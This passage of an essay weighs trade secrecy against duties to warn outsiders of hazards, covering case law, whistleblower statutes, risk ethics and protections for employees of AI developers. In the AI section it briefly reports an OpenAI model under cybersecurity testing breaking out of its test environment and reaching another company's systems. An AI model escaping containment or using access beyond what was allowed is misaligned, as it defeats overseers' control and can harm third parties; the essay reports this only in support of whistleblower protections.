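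Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe business freedom as one of several Charter rights that can conflict, along with property, privacy and the freedom to receive information. They regard trade secrecy as a conditional entitlement that somebody other than its owner should be able to review. Their main example is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency said that explaining the assessment would reveal its trade secrets. The Court held that the agency's claim did not settle the question, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests in each case.

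The customer had applied to the phone company and had no contract with the credit agency, so an outsider's interest counted against a trade secret in this case. But the case rested on data protection law, which gives people access to information about themselves and so would not cover figures on a chimney's emissions.

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The protection against compelled speech is much weaker for commercial facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would owe court costs, and the Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. The difference also makes sense on Paine's theory, because a child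 who salutes has to express a belief she may not hold, whereas the lawyer only had to state a fact about court costs.

xAI wants to narrow this rule in the lawsuit over California's training data law that also contains its takings claim. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Sokhansanj points out that this would cast doubt on many financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosure laws. A notice about vapour would be among the first to go, since it advertises nothing and proposes no sale.

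The trial judge sided with California, but his reasons do little to help the residents. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he started from a recent precedent on laws that make a company address the public directly. Such laws generally face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, unless the speech they require is commercial. He found that the training data summaries probably were commercial speech, because they inform current and potential users of an AI model. He therefore applied an easier test, but still thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point.

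The residents are not potential customers for the coating. If a disclosure gets the easier test only when it informs customers, then a law requiring the factory to warn its neighbours about poison could face a harder test than a law about datasets. Courts would probably avoid such a strange result. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". A warning about toxic air could also survive strict scrutiny if the legislature kept it short and factual, since it is hard to think of a more compelling reason to make somebody speak. But the doctrine developed around disclosures from sellers to buyers, and it is poorly suited to disclosures meant for outsiders.

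### Sellers, bystanders and harm

Paine's theory seems at first to have the same gap. She accepts that a seller must tell buyers about hidden defects and about health and safety risks from using the goods. But she thinks duties to disclose generally arise from specific undertakings and relationships, and that people otherwise have a right to remain silent. The residents have no such relationship with the factory. Read narrowly, her theory would require the owners to warn a customer who buys a tin of coating, but not a neighbour who never chose to deal with the factory.

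She doesn't have to accept this. She says that acquiring specific information can also create a duty to disclose, and someone who learns that his factory is poisoning people has acquired fairly specific information. A seller also owes a buyer a safety warning for two reasons. One is that she paid for sound goods, which doesn't extend to the factory's neighbours. The other is that he has exposed her to a danger that he knows about and she can't see, and the factory has done the same to the neighbours.

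American courts similarly changed their minds about defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), part of a car's drive shaft had apparently come loose, and the car swerved into another one. The driver of the second car had bought nothing from the manufacturer. The Supreme Court of California allowed her claim, and said that bystanders should if anything get more protection than buyers, because a buyer can at least inspect a car or choose a reputable maker. The case was about compensation for injuries, but the reasoning applies at least as well to warnings, because a person who can't inspect, choose or refuse a product has more need to be told about its risks.

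The liberal tradition to which the owners appeal would not help them much either. John Stuart Mill, a strong opponent of paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others. He opposed most restrictions on selling poisons because they would interfere with buyers who had innocent uses for them. Instead, he thought the state could require a label warning of the danger without violating anybody's liberty, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that he has a poison. The residents can't wish not to know about the vapour either, and unlike the buyers, they didn't choose the risk.

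A freedom that stops at harm to others can't include a freedom to hide a factory's poisonous vapour from the neighbours, since hiding it adds to the harm. The owners also can't object that a warning would take away their freedom to run the factory as they like, because that freedom never included poisoning the neighbours.

The owners again have a stronger case with the radon, where silence is only a failure to help. Paine's background right to silence gives them some support here, and people who think that individuals have no duty to rescue strangers will think the same of companies. Mill, by contrast, held that people may answer for harm they allow as well as harm they cause. He wanted society to be much more cautious about compelling them to act, but he gave saving a life as an example of what a person could rightly be made to do, and a warning about the radon could save several lives.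 The tank beside the river is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether imposing a risk can itself wrong somebody.

The liberty argument is strongest when applied to what people at the factory think and say to one another. Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague that she has a bad feeling about one of the tank's valves. If the company had to publish every such message, engineers would stop writing them, and the tank would be less safe. This is Paine's point about the diary, and it applies to employees too. A law could respect it by requiring the owners to publish measurements, failures and test results while keeping employees' discussions of them private. In American aviation, pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names and then makes the reports public. That would also work for the engineer. If her bad feeling is the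 only sign that the tank may fail, the town needs to hear about the valve but doesn't need to know who raised the concern.

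## Can a promise of confidentiality bind someone who learns of a danger?

The technician who knows about the vapour and the engineer who worries about the valve both agreed to keep the factory's secrets, although the residents they could warn made no such promise. If the agreement binds the technician and the engineer, the owners can keep the town uninformed without having to show that they own the test file or deserve a reward for it.

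### What the technician owes

The owners let the technician see their files because she had promised not to pass them on. She took the job and the salary on those terms, and she would treat the owners badly if she accepted their trust and then broke her promise. Like Lemley and Paine, the American Law Institute points out that employers who could not rely on confidentiality would have to restrict what their staff know.

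This argument applies to the test file better than the earlier ones did, because a promise to keep information secret can bind whether or not the information is worth money. American law partly supports this view. A current employee owes her employer a duty of loyalty, and if she gives outsiders valuable confidential information, the Institute thinks a court should ask whether she was disloyal rather than what kind of information she disclosed.

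She could reply that she never agreed to hide a poison. When she signed a general form on her first day, she was thinking of recipes. But nobody lists every secret in a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the owners now show her the test results and offer her $100,000 for a new promise that names the vapour. Her consent is then as clear as it could be, but the agreement looks worse than before.

The agreement looks worse because it harms the residents. We usually respect contracts because both sides expect to gain and nobody else loses much. Here the technician gains $100,000, the owners avoid lawsuits that would cost them more, and the residents keep breathing the vapour. Two people can't cancel a debt that one of them owes to a third. Similarly, if the owners have to stop the vapour or warn people about it, they can't escape that duty by writing silence into an employment contract.

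The owners may also argue that the technician's promise binds her even though their own silence is wrong. She did not decide to release the vapour, so the residents' claim is against the owners. But she would then have promised to help the owners wrong the residents, and hardly anyone thinks a getaway driver must keep his word to bank robbers.

The radon case is harder, because the owners did not cause the radon and may be doing nothing unjust by keeping quiet. Her promise has some force here. Still, she has whatever duty anyone has to save lives when it takes little sacrifice, and she can't remove that duty by promising her employer to ignore it. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should stop to pull a child out of a pond, though he owes the friend an explanation.

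He also still owes the friend lunch. Similarly, a technician who warns the residents must still keep quiet about everything they don't need to know. She may tell them what the vapour is and how much of it they are breathing, but she may not give them the process notes.

### When courts let employees speak

In the English case *Gartside v Outram* (1856), an employer had allegedly falsified sales notes to cheat his customers and told an employee to say nothing. The court held that the employee could leave and tell the customers, because nobody can owe a duty of confidence about "iniquity". This rule helps people whom a firm is defrauding, but it does not clearly help the residents if the vapour is legal, as it may well be if no regulator has heard of it yet.

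The Court of Appeal went much further in *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985). Lion made the Intoximeter, which the police used to measure the alcohol in drivers' blood. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press. The documents suggested that the device had faults that could have led courts to convict innocent drivers. Lion obtained an order against publication, but the Court of Appeal lifted it.

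The judges accepted that the information was confidential and that the employees had taken it unlawfully. They did not find that Lion had behaved badly, or that any driver had been wrongly convicted. Lord Justice Griffiths saw "no sensible reason" to limit the defence to cases of wrongdoing. The court weighed the public interest in keeping confidences against the public interest in knowing about the faults, and found the second greater because people's liberty was at stake. The drivers were outsiders too, since the device was a police instrument and they could not choose another brand.

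The court did not give employees a general licence to telephone newspapers. Lord Justice Stephenson distinguished what the public needs to know from what merely interests it, and said that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another "responsible body" instead of the press. (The police would have been an awkward choice here, since they were the ones using the device.)

In a comment, the American Law Institute predicts that US courts would allow disclosures relevant to public health or safety. The prediction covers lawful dangers as well, because the comment lists safety and the commission of a crime or tort as alternatives, so either should be enough. The comment also does not limit the privilege to reports to officials, although a court would consider the purpose of the disclosure and how the person got the information.

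But the comment is a forecast, and the Institute says its trade secret rules do not govern suits for breach of contract. The technician might therefore defeat the trade secret claim and still be sued for breaching the agreement she signed. She could argue that a court should not enforce a restraint whose likely harm to the public outweighs the employer's interest in it. That argument is respectable, but she could not count on it succeeding.

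Article 5 of the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, provided they acted to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" presumably cover more than illegal activity, so knowingly letting people breathe a legal poison could qualify. An honest doubt about a device like Lion's fits less well, since it can arise without anyone having misbehaved. Article 5 also has exceptions for freedom of expression and for legitimate interests recognised by EU or national law, which might cover such a case. None of these exceptions is limited to reports to officials.

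The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is clearer but much narrower. It gives immunity under federal and state trade secret law to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosing the secret in a court filing made under seal.

Congress based this provision on a draft of law professor Peter Menell's article *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). Menell argues that the routine agreements firms need to protect their secrets can also deter the people best placed to report crimes. He proposes letting employees take the evidence to a trusted intermediary who keeps it sealed, so that the state learns about the crime without revealing the secrets to competitors. He also wanted confidentiality agreements to include notice of this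 right, and under the Act, employers who omit the notice lose some of the remedies they could otherwise claim.

Menell's argument is strong where there is a law to enforce, because an honest firm loses almost nothing. But if the vapour is legal, the technician has no violation to report, so the Act does not protect her even if she tells only the environmental agency. If the vapour is illegal, the residents still have to wait for the agency to act. Menell treats the possibility of an untrustworthy intermediary as a limit of his proposal.

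The technician's position therefore varies a good deal from one rule to the next:

| Rule | Does it cover a legal but dangerous vapour? | Whom may she tell? |
|---|---|---|
| *Gartside v Outram* | No | The people the firm is cheating |
| *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* | Yes, if the public interest is strong enough | The press, or sometimes only a responsible body |
| American Law Institute | Probably | Depends on the circumstances |
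| Article 5 of the EU directive | Yes, if hiding it is misconduct or wrongdoing, and perhaps otherwise | Anyone, if she acts in the public interest |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | An official or a lawyer, in confidence |

### Mistakes, grudges and candour

There are respectable reasons to prefer the narrower rules. One is that employees can be wrong. Suppose the technician confuses micrograms with milligrams and tells the town that its air is 1,000 times as toxic as it is. Families sell their houses at a loss, and the factory may close. An official would probably have caught the error. If the technician has also published part of the recipe, that part can't be made secret again.

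This is a good reason to require that she have a reasonable belief and go to an official first when there is time, but a weaker reason to forbid her ever to go further. The EU's separate Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which covers breaches of EU law, protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. It is also easier to correct a false alarm, which the owners can answer by publishing their air readings, than a false reassurance, which the residents have no way to correct.

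Employees may also act from spite. The American Law Institute would hold a former employee liable for publishing trade secrets in revenge for losing his job, whereas the judges in *Lion Laboratories* said the informer's motive made no difference. For hazard information the English view seems better, since a technician's hatred of her boss doesn't make a vapour less toxic. A rule that disqualified resentful employees would also let a firm weaken a warning by firing the person about to give it. Spite is still a reason to check an employee's claims, and to punish her if she also discloses the firm's process notes.

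The most serious objection to letting employees reveal a danger is that people inside the company would be less candid with each other, as they would be if it had to publish its engineers' messages. If any employee might go to the newspapers, the owners will show the test file to fewer people. The technician might then never have seen the results, and the residents would be no better informed.

Some of this would surely happen, and it is hard to know how much. But the owners can usually prevent a leak about the vapour by fitting a filter or warning the residents themselves. If the exception covers only dangers that the firm has neither dealt with nor disclosed, a firm that acts on its engineers' worries has little to fear when they speak frankly. Secrecy also gives managers less reason to listen to an engineer who is worried about the valve, because they know that nobody can go over their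 heads.

### Employees of AI developers

Employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often worry about things that are not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report violations of law.

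Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2m of vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. His choice resembles that of the technician offered $100,000, except that he stood to lose money he had already earned.

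California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly frees employees of AI developers from promises of confidentiality. It requires developers to publish certain safety information and forbids them to silence or punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage. The law protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter, but not those who tell the press.

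It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This restriction seems unwise, because a programmer in another department may discover the danger first.

The threshold of 50 casualties or $1bn in damage seems to leave out a lot. Sayidali and colleagues report a recent incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to show that it risked that much harm.

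Employees without special protection have to connect their concerns to illegal conduct. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company for retaliation under California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He alleges that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. His complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". He would have less need to link the neglect to unlawful acts if the law protected warnings about danger as such.

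OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the allegation to work with an outside evaluation organisation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the researchers say they were punished for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Whoever is right, an outside evaluator is not among the recipients SB 53 lists.

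A broader bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect people who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has no casualty threshold. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it includes contractors and former employees, and they would need only to act in good faith, without proving that anyone broke the law.

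In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass in some form. Senators were still fighting over other parts of that bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), so in mid-November AI employees still had no federal protection written specifically for them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other frontier AI bills that were pending in early December. None of them would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would presumably survive.

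Grassley's bill would protect an AI company employee in the technician's position if she told the government about a danger that broke no law. Like SB 53, the bill is designed for reports to officials and within the company, so if she warned the public directly, she would still have to hope that judges would rule as they did in *Lion Laboratories*.

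## What does a firm owe people it has never dealt with?

Employees have to decide whether to warn the public only when their employers have not. If anyone must tell the residents about the vapour, it is surely the owners who release it. The owners' arguments for secrecy are weak, but that does not prove they have a duty to speak, so the residents need a separate argument for that duty. Similarly, a man may have no good reason to refuse to lend his neighbour a ladder and still have no obligation to lend it.

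### The duty to warn

American tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, generally doesn't require them to help strangers in danger unless they caused the danger. According to the American Law Institute's digest of tort law, someone who realises that his act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if he had no reason to expect the risk when he acted. A golfer who hits his ball down an empty course isn't being careless, but if a woman then walks into its path, he must shout to warn her. The factory's owners are in the same position if they opened the factory in good faith and learned only later that the vapour was toxic.

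Courts have sometimes required action even from people who did not cause the danger. The sociologist Gary Marx opens *Legal Secrets*, his review of Kim Lane Scheppele's 1988 book of the same name, by asking whether a psychologist must disclose a patient's threat to kill a former girlfriend, and he answers yes. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The victim, Tatiana Tarasoff, had never dealt with the psychologist, and most people would take his duty of confidence to his patient more seriously than a firm's interest in its test results. If he still owed her some protection, the owners, who made the vapour themselves, should owe the residents at least as much.

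This is a good argument, but it does not cover every case. The psychologist knew who was in danger, whereas nobody can say which residents the vapour will make ill. The argument also leaves open whether a firm wrongs the people who live beside a tank that never fails, which depends on whether putting people at risk can itself wrong them.

### A right not to be put at risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) discusses Nozick's question of how likely an action must be to kill someone before it violates her rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. Otherwise, a theory of rights needs a threshold. Nozick doubted that it could provide one, since in the same tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights.

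Hansson instead assumes that each person has a right not to have others put her health or property at risk, and that this right is prima facie, meaning it holds unless something overrides it. To work out what can override it, he proposes a rule, finds a case where it gives the wrong result, and revises the rule.

If we allow any risk whose total benefits outweigh its total harms, a polluting factory could put the whole burden on its neighbours, as long as the rest of Sweden gained more than they lost. If we allow only risks that benefit the person who bears them, anyone in Stockholm could stop the traffic, since strangers' driving does nothing for her. But drivers put one another at much the same risk, and nearly everyone is better off if they all may drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, and buy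 something made near somebody else's home.

Even a system of such exchanges could be unfair if one class got the safe jobs and another got dangerous ones that left it barely better off than it would be without society. Hansson therefore allows a risk only if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves the person exposed to it better off.

Hansson's rule answers the objection that every activity puts somebody at risk. Drivers don't need each pedestrian's permission, because pedestrians benefit from a system that lets people drive. But the rule is stricter than a comparison of total costs and benefits. With a warning, the tank beside the river was worth $5m to society, but the town was still $41m worse off than with no tank. Under the rule, a warning would not be enough, and those who gained from the coating would have to make the arrangement benefit the town.

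The rule does not mention secrecy, and the owners might claim that their factory satisfies it because the residents use petrol and medicines whose production puts other people at risk. But a system in which factories tell their neighbours about serious dangers is better for the neighbours than one in which they don't. Since telling them usually places little burden on the factories, the secretive system is hard to defend as fair.

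Hansson also points out that, under his rule, the owners must justify exposing Ms Smith in particular, not just accepting a certain amount of risk somewhere. If they conceal the risk, they never have to give her a reason. They may not even know how strong her claim is. Researchers on a project at Stockholm University propose that how stringent a person's right against risk is depends on their attitude to risk. If that is correct, the owners can't find out how much Ms Smith minds the risk without telling her about it.

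The owners might say that if the vapour were really hurting people, somebody would notice. Hansson explains why this may not happen. He imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five people in every 1,000 who come into contact with it:

- One causes a liver cancer so rare that doctors can identify every victim.
- Another raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. A study would find the increase, but nobody could say which patients owed their illness to the chemical.
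- The last raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which researchers could not tell from chance.

As a rough rule, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least about a tenth of the existing rate. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a chemical could kill almost one more in every 100 without any study showing it. Yet the usual proposals treat a risk of death as a concern once it exceeds one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the vapour causes lung cancer, the owners' air readings and laboratory tests may be the only evidence the residents will ever have.

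### Agreeing to a risk

A second argument for disclosure is that people can't accept a risk they don't know about. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that informed consent began in medicine to protect patients' autonomy, and that people have since proposed using it to legitimise technological risks.

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) separates the risks we choose, such as diet drinks, from those that society imposes on us. Some people only seem to have chosen a risk. Shrader-Frechette (2007) observes that American standards permit enough radiation at work to cause one additional fatal cancer a year for every 400 workers. The limits apply separately to each source or type of exposure, so workers typically don't know their total risk. She argues that they need this information to give informed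 consent, because most scientists think the effects of radiation add up. Residents downwind have not agreed to anything, whereas these workers at least took a paid job.

But consent also requires the power to refuse, and the comparison with medicine fails here because a patient can decline an operation without stopping anyone else from having one. Hansson notes that if every resident had to agree to every risk, each of us could veto our neighbours' cars and coal fires, and nobody could do anything. So the owners can't be required to get everyone's permission.

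The fact that people can't veto a risk doesn't entitle firms to leave them uninformed about it. A citizen can't veto a tax either, but she is entitled to know about it because she can vote against the politicians who introduced it. If a collective decision is to substitute for individual consent, the people making it have to know what they are deciding.

This also helps answer the objection that a warning is useless to people who can't act on it. Some residents can't afford to move, and shutting the windows gives them only limited protection. Caulfield gives good reasons not to expect too much from published information. Many workers don't know their rights to overtime pay or the minimum wage, even though these rights are public, and many who do know them never enforce them.

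However, people who can do little alone can block a project together, even if not all of them understand the chemistry. Shrader-Frechette reported in 1991 that public opposition had defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the United States over the previous ten years. Dow Chemical gave up a planned petrochemical complex in California after spending $4.5m seeking approval. Townspeople in Illinois dug trenches across the roads to a landfill.

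A firm probably sees these episodes as a reason to say less. Industry spokesmen blamed them on ignorance and paranoia, and Shrader-Frechette agrees that ignorance of science is widespread. After people in Santa Clara County, California, discovered chemicals in three public wells, 75% of the residents surveyed said their water was unsafe to drink, and some of them may well have been wrong.

People who disagree with an expert may understand the risk correctly but care about who bears it, which an average probability of death leaves out. The experts' own standards were not very consistent either. In the years before 1982, American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save the life of someone in a car and $5m to save a steelworker.

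Experts can also be mistaken, and Hansson argues that for non-experts this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose engineers put the chance of a tank failing at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they are wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The possible error adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the figure they reported, so it is not irrational for a resident to distrust that figure.

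False alarms do damage, so a firm should explain its results as well as publish them. But secrecy also leaves people misinformed. Residents who have never heard of the vapour assume they face no risk from it, which is a worse mistake than most they might make after reading the file.

### A bargain that includes the neighbours

Risch defends trade secrets using John Rawls's idea that just rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy. People tend to value what they have created more than others do, but they also want to build on other people's work. Someone who did not know whether she would be the inventor or the imitator might well agree to limited protection for secrets.

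Bone objects that real companies would protest against terms that hypothetical ones had accepted. Risch thinks this is irrelevant because people who know their own position are biased, and the veil of ignorance is meant to remove that bias. He concedes that the argument doesn't lead to any particular set of rules.

He weighs the interests of creators against those of people who want to build on their work. But if the veil is to remove bias, the people behind it must also consider that they may live downwind of a factory. They could still agree to protect production know-how, since a neighbour usually loses nothing when a court stops a rival from stealing a recipe, but they would look much harder at a rule that let firms hide dangers.

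Suppose 10,000 people live near the tank. If it fails, each of them suffers $1m of damage and gets $100,000 from the bankrupt firm. If the owners keep their secret, each resident has a 1% chance of losing $900,000, an expected loss of $9,000. If the owners warn the town, the chance falls to 0.4% and each resident pays $500 toward precautions, so she expects to lose $4,100 in total.

Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off. They would choose the warning, because the residents have the worst prospects and the warning improves them. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare instead. They would still choose the warning, since it leaves society $55m better off. Hansson objects that there is no single rule for risky choices that everyone in such a bargain would follow. This agreement partly answers him,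 because the people in this bargain don't need a single rule. If the tank could only strip the paint from parked cars, both rules would let the firm keep its secret, provided it paid for the damage.

Scheppele used a similar bargain to explain how judges decide disputes over secrets. In her theory, as summarised in *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* (Saks, 1990), people want to do well but above all to avoid personal disaster, so they would agree that anyone whose secret could cause a catastrophe must disclose it. Where less is at stake, they would let others keep shallow secrets but not deep ones, whose existence nobody suspects. They would require disclosure even of a shallow secret if one side had hardly any chance of discovering it.

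On this theory, the residents have a strong case because they don't suspect the vapour, it could ruin their lives, and only the owners have measured it. A sign saying the factory might be releasing poison wouldn't excuse the owners, since the rule about catastrophes also covers shallow secrets.

Scheppele argued against economic theories in which the law protects information that people pay to acquire, but not information they come by casually. In one of her cases, *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco after hearing, before the seller did, that the War of 1812 was over. The price rose 30–50% within a day, and the Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share the news.

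Saks gives a corporation's knowledge that it pollutes as an example of information the economic approach would not protect, because firms don't invest in acquiring it. So even Scheppele's opponents side with the residents here, but their reason is weak, because the factory's owners did pay for their air samples. A theory that rewards investment would protect the owners' file but not a manager who had merely noticed a strange smell. Scheppele's theory avoids this problem because its test is what the secret could do to the person who doesn't know it.

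Marx points out that only one person classified Scheppele's cases, and that she had little more than one psychological study to show that ordinary people think this way. Her rules also mostly concern people who deal with each other. But the residents have even more reason to insist on a rule that protects them because, unlike a buyer who suspects that the seller is hiding something, they have no deal to call off.

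### When a firm can simply stop

Caulfield sees disclosure as a means to an end, and he tests this view on pay, which many people want employers to publish to prevent discrimination. He imagines Joseph, whose car records everywhere it goes. After a murder in the area, a neighbour tells Joseph to publish the record. Joseph is not the murderer, so publishing it would achieve nothing. Likewise, a firm that pays fairly has no reason to publish its salaries. In another version, Joseph is holding someone captive. He ought to let the captive go, and it would be odd to tell him instead to publish his car's movements so that somebody can stop him.

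By the same reasoning, a factory that is poisoning its neighbours ought to stop, and publishing the test file is a poor substitute. Caulfield sees transparency mainly as a way to police firms that we don't expect to behave well. He compares it to scanning shoes at airports, which is a sensible policy even though an innocent traveller has no duty to offer her shoes for scanning.

He is right about dangers that a firm can remove completely, but often it can't. A safer valve would still leave a 0.4% chance that the tank will fail, and the town needs to know this to build a flood wall or plan an evacuation. Other measures can also fail. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain his patient. They let the man go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman he later killed.

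According to the argument from consent, the owners owe the residents a say in the risks they face, as well as safety. If that is right, a valve can't replace telling the residents about those risks, even if it keeps them safe, just as a surgeon who operates without permission can't make up for it by operating well.

Caulfield denies that employers must help employees with all their plans. He relies on Thomas Nagel's view that everyone has a reason to relieve a stranger's headache, but not to help him climb a mountain. Caulfield thinks an employee's wish to know how her pay compares with her colleagues' is more like the wish to climb a mountain. The residents' wish to keep poison out of their lungs is much more like the wish to be rid of a headache, so his distinction counts in their favour when the danger is serious, though probably not when they are merely curious about the factory.

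### Five conditions

These arguments support a duty to disclose hazard information to outsiders when all of the following are true:

- The firm's activity creates the risk.
- The risk is serious, either for particular people or because of how many it could harm.
- The information bears on what people can do, individually or through politics and the courts.
- No less revealing measure would do as much for them.
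- Disclosure would not create a greater danger.

The requirement that the firm create the risk excludes the radon case, though an ordinary duty to help people in danger may well require a warning there. It also excludes some of the disclosures that Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, would like the law to require. She is concerned with secrets that society needs but that neither reverse engineering nor independent invention will reveal, including the know-how for making crucial medical supplies. There may be a case for making a company share its vaccine recipe in an epidemic, but because the company did not cause the epidemic, that case rests on a duty to help. Sharing the recipe would also require the company to give up much more than issuing a warning would.

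A firm can have a duty to warn people of a danger before it is certain that the danger exists. Hansson describes a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. He can still sensibly refuse to let somebody point it at his head and pull the trigger. The greater the possible harm, the less evidence a firm should need to justify a warning, provided that it says how uncertain it is.

Suppose first that the factory's storeroom leaks a trace of solvent, raising each resident's chance of a fatal cancer by one in 50 million. In a town of 10,000, the leak will almost certainly never kill anyone. Under the conditions, the owners may keep the solvent secret if naming it would reveal the secret of the coating. But if residents breathe similar traces from 1,000 sources, the total risk is one in 50,000, which is no longer trivial. As with the workers' radiation, someone must be able to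 add up the doses.

Suppose the vapour gives lung cancer to one resident in 200, or 50 people in the town. The owners cause this harm, and the residents could use the file to protect themselves, see a doctor, sue or demand a filter. Nobody could do much harm with a table of air readings. The owners should therefore publish what the vapour is, how much of it people are breathing and what it does to them. They may keep the process notes secret, because reading them would not make the residents safer. If the name of the vapour helps a competitor, the law can restrict copying instead.

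Suppose a research company keeps an engineered virus that has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping. If it escaped, it would kill 10 million of the country's 60 million people. Each person's risk of dying is only one in six million, below even the strictest of the usual limits. The danger would therefore count as trivial under a test based only on individual risk.

Hansson explains why averages are a poor guide to catastrophic risks. If a seat belt rule reduces the expected number of road deaths, it will almost certainly reduce the actual number too, because there are so many accidents. Nuclear wars and viruses that kill a sixth of the population are too rare for their effects to average out in this way. Such risks are serious because of their scale, and everyone in the country has a claim to know about them.

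A warning would not help most of them individually, since they can't move away from a pandemic. But they can decide together whether to allow this research, how strict the containment must be and how much to spend on preparing for a leak. To make those decisions, they need to know that the company has such a virus, how bad an escape could be and how often its containment has failed.

Outsiders don't need the virus's genetic sequence, and publishing it could help somebody make the virus on purpose. Sometimes even a general description of the danger will tell a competent biologist what to try. The company then has a good reason not to publish that description and to be careful about who sees it, but that reason doesn't justify keeping it from everyone.

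## How have chemical and pesticide laws separated secrets from hazards?

Legislators and regulators have had to write rules, covering tens of thousands of chemicals, that make companies publish what a chemical does to people but let them keep their process notes secret. The hardest part has been deciding how to treat the chemical's name, because neighbours may need it to find out what they are breathing or drinking, and competitors may use it to copy the product.

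### What workers may know

In 1983, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Hazard Communication Standard, which requires companies that make or import chemicals to assess the hazards and describe them on labels and safety data sheets. These go to every employer that buys the product. A sheet normally also gives the chemical's name and the precautions for handling it. The company may leave out the name if it is a trade secret, but it must still list the hazards and precautions.

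According to OSHA (1985), nearly everyone who took part in writing the rule accepted that workers should learn about hazards, but they disagreed about disclosing chemical names. Unions wanted the names so that they could evaluate the dangers for themselves. Employers who bought chemicals took a similar view, because they too had to rely on the seller's word. Manufacturers answered that a name can be a legitimate secret and that a business may depend on keeping it.

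The unions had a good point. A data sheet lists what the manufacturer thinks the hazards are. If the manufacturer has missed a study or has not looked very hard, a worker who knows the chemical's name can learn about the hazards from somebody else.

OSHA's standard let companies withhold trade-secret chemical names from workers, but not from health professionals who were looking after exposed workers, needed the name and could keep it confidential. In May 1985 a federal appeals court upheld most of the standard but told OSHA to give workers and their unions access on similar terms. The court also said companies could not keep a name secret if a competitor could readily discover it by reverse engineering. This makes sense because if any rival can buy a tin and identify the solvent, withholding its name hides it only from people without laboratories, such as workers and neighbours.

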